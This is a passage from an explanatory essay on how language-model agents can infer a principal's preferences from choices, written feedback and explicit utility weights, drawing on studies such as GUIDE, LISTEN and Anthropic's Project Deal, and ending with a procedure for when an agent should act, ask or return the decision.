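Some people can't say what a month is worth but can easily choose between two leases. Choices can also be very informative. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, two of the harder ones were enough to match a written prompt.

Suppose the memo has left the model with two equally probable sets of weights, 50, 30 and 20 or 80, 15 and 5. It asks the manager to choose between two imaginary leases without a break clause. One costs $8,500 a month and is free in five months, and the other costs $9,500 and is free now. With the first set of weights, the firm prefers the immediate lease by 12.5 points. With the second, it prefers the cheaper one by 7.5. People don't always choose in line with their weights, so the model allows for some noise:

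P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[U(x) − U(y)]/T))

A larger T means noisier choices. If T is 10 points, a firm with the first set of weights picks the immediate lease 78% of the time and a firm with the second set picks it 32% of the time. When the manager picks it, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first set from 50% to 71%. A second, equally informative choice in the same direction would raise it to 85%. The first choice alone changes the decision, because A had the higher average utility before it and B leads by 66.3 to 58.8 after it.

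In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used this approach to predict which news articles people would read. GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter and guessed their order of importance. A program then picked the most informative comparison, GPT-4 put it into words, and the program updated the features' weights based on the person's answer. Given the same answers, the program predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. Predictions based on people's own rankings of the ten features were poor, which is further evidence that an order of priorities isn't enough.

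With a better starting guess, a person has to answer fewer comparisons. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) had a language model estimate amounts such as what a traveller would pay to save an hour, then converted these into the centre of a prior over utility weights. Before any choices were observed, this prior predicted people's decisions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior across seven datasets. The advantage was often brief, and on three of the datasets a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. On a measure that penalizes overconfidence, the model's guesses were about as informative as a survey of 6 to 40 people.

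The model was also far too overconfident. When Arcanjo and colleagues prompted it for a plausible range around each amount, they had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the program could learn properly from people's choices, and they ended up setting the width themselves. Their model also worked from personal details such as age and income, with no memo. Those details raised accuracy from 47% to 62% for journeys in London but lowered it from 57% to 52% for American car buyers. On most of the data, the model helped mainly through its general knowledge of the decision.

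*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with what a person writes. It tracks 200 possible sets of weights. If an investor writes "I love volatility", a language model identifies which preferences the remark concerns and in which direction, and a program makes the matching sets more probable. Comparisons update the same sets. *LILO* (2025) instead uses a language model to turn written feedback into comparisons, then fits a utility function to them.

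In simulations with five kinds of investor and 75 portfolios, *GUIDE* had a mean regret of 0.278 after one exchange, compared with 0.678 for Handa and colleagues' system. By the fifth exchange, its regret was 0.038. But a version that asked only for comparisons started at 0.279, so the early lead came mostly from survey data on real investors and from a search for relevant preferences at the start of the conversation. For two of the investors, the full system's regret later rose, and the comparisons-only version ended with lower regret. More questions can make a good estimate worse, so a system should stop asking once its recommendation is stable.

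These results probably overstate how well *GUIDE* works. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the systems it beat used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The simulated investors also had additive utility functions, as *GUIDE* assumes, but real people's preferences may not be additive.

### Writing out the utility function

A model can also turn the memo straight into explicit weights and let a program apply them. The system built by Jovine and colleagues, called LISTEN, has a version that works like this:

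1. The language model reads the description and proposes a weight for each attribute.
2. A program puts the attributes on a common scale, scores every option and finds the winner.
3. The language model sees the winner's full details, criticizes the choice and revises the weights.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 25 times in the main experiments.

The third step lets the model catch a misreading. If weights of 70, 20 and 10 produce lease A, the model can raise the weight on delay because a six-month wait conflicts with "we also need to move soon". But the principal adds no new information, so the loop can't supply the $400 figure that was missing from the memo.

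A second version of LISTEN does without weights. The model picks a favourite from each of several random batches, then chooses among the favourites.

Jovine and colleagues tested both versions on two sets of flights, 77 pairs of headphones and 4,938 university exam timetables. For each set, one person with experience of the task wrote a description and ranked the best options by hand. Both versions generally did at least as well as choosing at random, weighting every attribute equally or asking the model to rank everything at once. Four other people also tried to pick the best option from each description. Some did extremely well, but many of the choices weren't on the expert's list, which suggests that the descriptions left a lot open.

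The version with weights did poorly with requirements, which a weighted sum can't enforce. The shopper's description of the headphones listed features such as noise cancellation and 30 hours of battery life as requirements. When the researchers replaced the requirements with preferences, the version with weights improved significantly, while the tournament did about equally well with both descriptions.

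The researchers also deleted the person's priorities from the prompt, leaving only the definitions of the attributes. Llama 3.3 70B then did worse in the tournament on all four sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the results with and without the priorities mostly overlapped. A small model can thus choose reasonable options from its general idea of what people want while making little use of the person's stated priorities. A tester can detect this by running the same decision without them.

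### Showing the principal the trade-offs

Writing out the weights also lets the principal correct them. A manager can't easily judge whether 20 is the right weight for delay, but can check the price it implies. If the model's weights of 70, 20 and 10 put moving in a month sooner at $190 in monthly rent, a manager who would pay $400 can see that the figure is too low. The model should also report that these weights favour waiting six months for lease A over paying $2,000 more a month for B.

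*From Weights to Words* tested this kind of correction with about 900 people, who made 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some of them saw three statements about what the choice implied and could keep or remove each one. For the dilemmas, their corrections raised the system's accuracy on other choices by 4.5 percentage points. The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

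For films, letting people keep or remove statements did not improve accuracy. People still preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes, by a wider margin than for the dilemmas. A description can therefore feel right without predicting what someone will choose, so a manager's approval is weak evidence that the weights are correct. Letting people choose a level for each preference, from "skip" to "love", improved the film predictions by 2.6 points.

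Approval is even less informative when the principal has never thought about the number. Slovic's work suggests that people often form a preference while answering, so a manager who sees "$190" may accept it because it sounds reasonable. Li and colleagues found no sign that answering GPT-4's questions shifted people's later judgements, but those questions didn't propose figures for people to approve. It is safer to ask for the manager's own figure before showing the model's estimate. If the two differ enough to change the lease, asking the manager to choose between two concrete examples can help settle which is closer.

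### Interviews in practice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and never checked back with the employee. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

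Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same instructions. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

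A completed deal shows that two agents agreed on a price, but not that the buyer's agent chose well from the more than 500 items on sale. To calculate regret, the researchers would have needed to know how much each person valued the other items. The survey asked people about fairness and satisfaction, and how they ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales. Those answers are useful, but they can't show whether an agent missed a better purchase.

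The interviews also collected prices, so the agents had some of the payoffs as numbers and didn't have to infer everything from prose. The prices seem to have mattered more than the bargaining instructions. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that difference came from their higher asking prices.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic saw this as an uncannily accurate model of his preferences. The agent had evidently found something he liked, but a second identical snowboard is usually worth much less than the first. Asking whether he already owned one might have prevented the purchase. A future version of the experiment could measure such mistakes by having people price a sample of the items before trading starts.

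### When to act, ask or hand the decision back

These methods suggest the following procedure for a model with an ambiguous memo:

1. Remove the options that fail a clear requirement. If a word such as "need" could be a requirement or a preference, and the difference would change the choice, ask which it is.
2. Score the remaining options with a wide range of weights that fit the memo. If one option always wins, or the others are never much better, choose it.
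3. Otherwise, look for the question most likely to change the choice, and ask it if the expected gain is worth the principal's time. A question about an amount will usually be more useful than one about importance.
4. If the principal can't give an amount, offer two or three choices between concrete examples. Stop when further answers are unlikely to change the recommendation.
5. State the recommendation and the trade-offs behind it. If the decision is easy to reverse and within the model's authority, act. If not, wait for the principal to confirm.
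6. Hand the decision back if the principal's answers still point to different options and the difference matters.

A model that hands the decision back to the manager can still narrow the list. It can tell the manager to take A if moving in a month sooner is worth less than about $180 a month, and B if it is worth $400 or more. Between those values, it can say that the choice depends on how much the firm would pay for the break clause.
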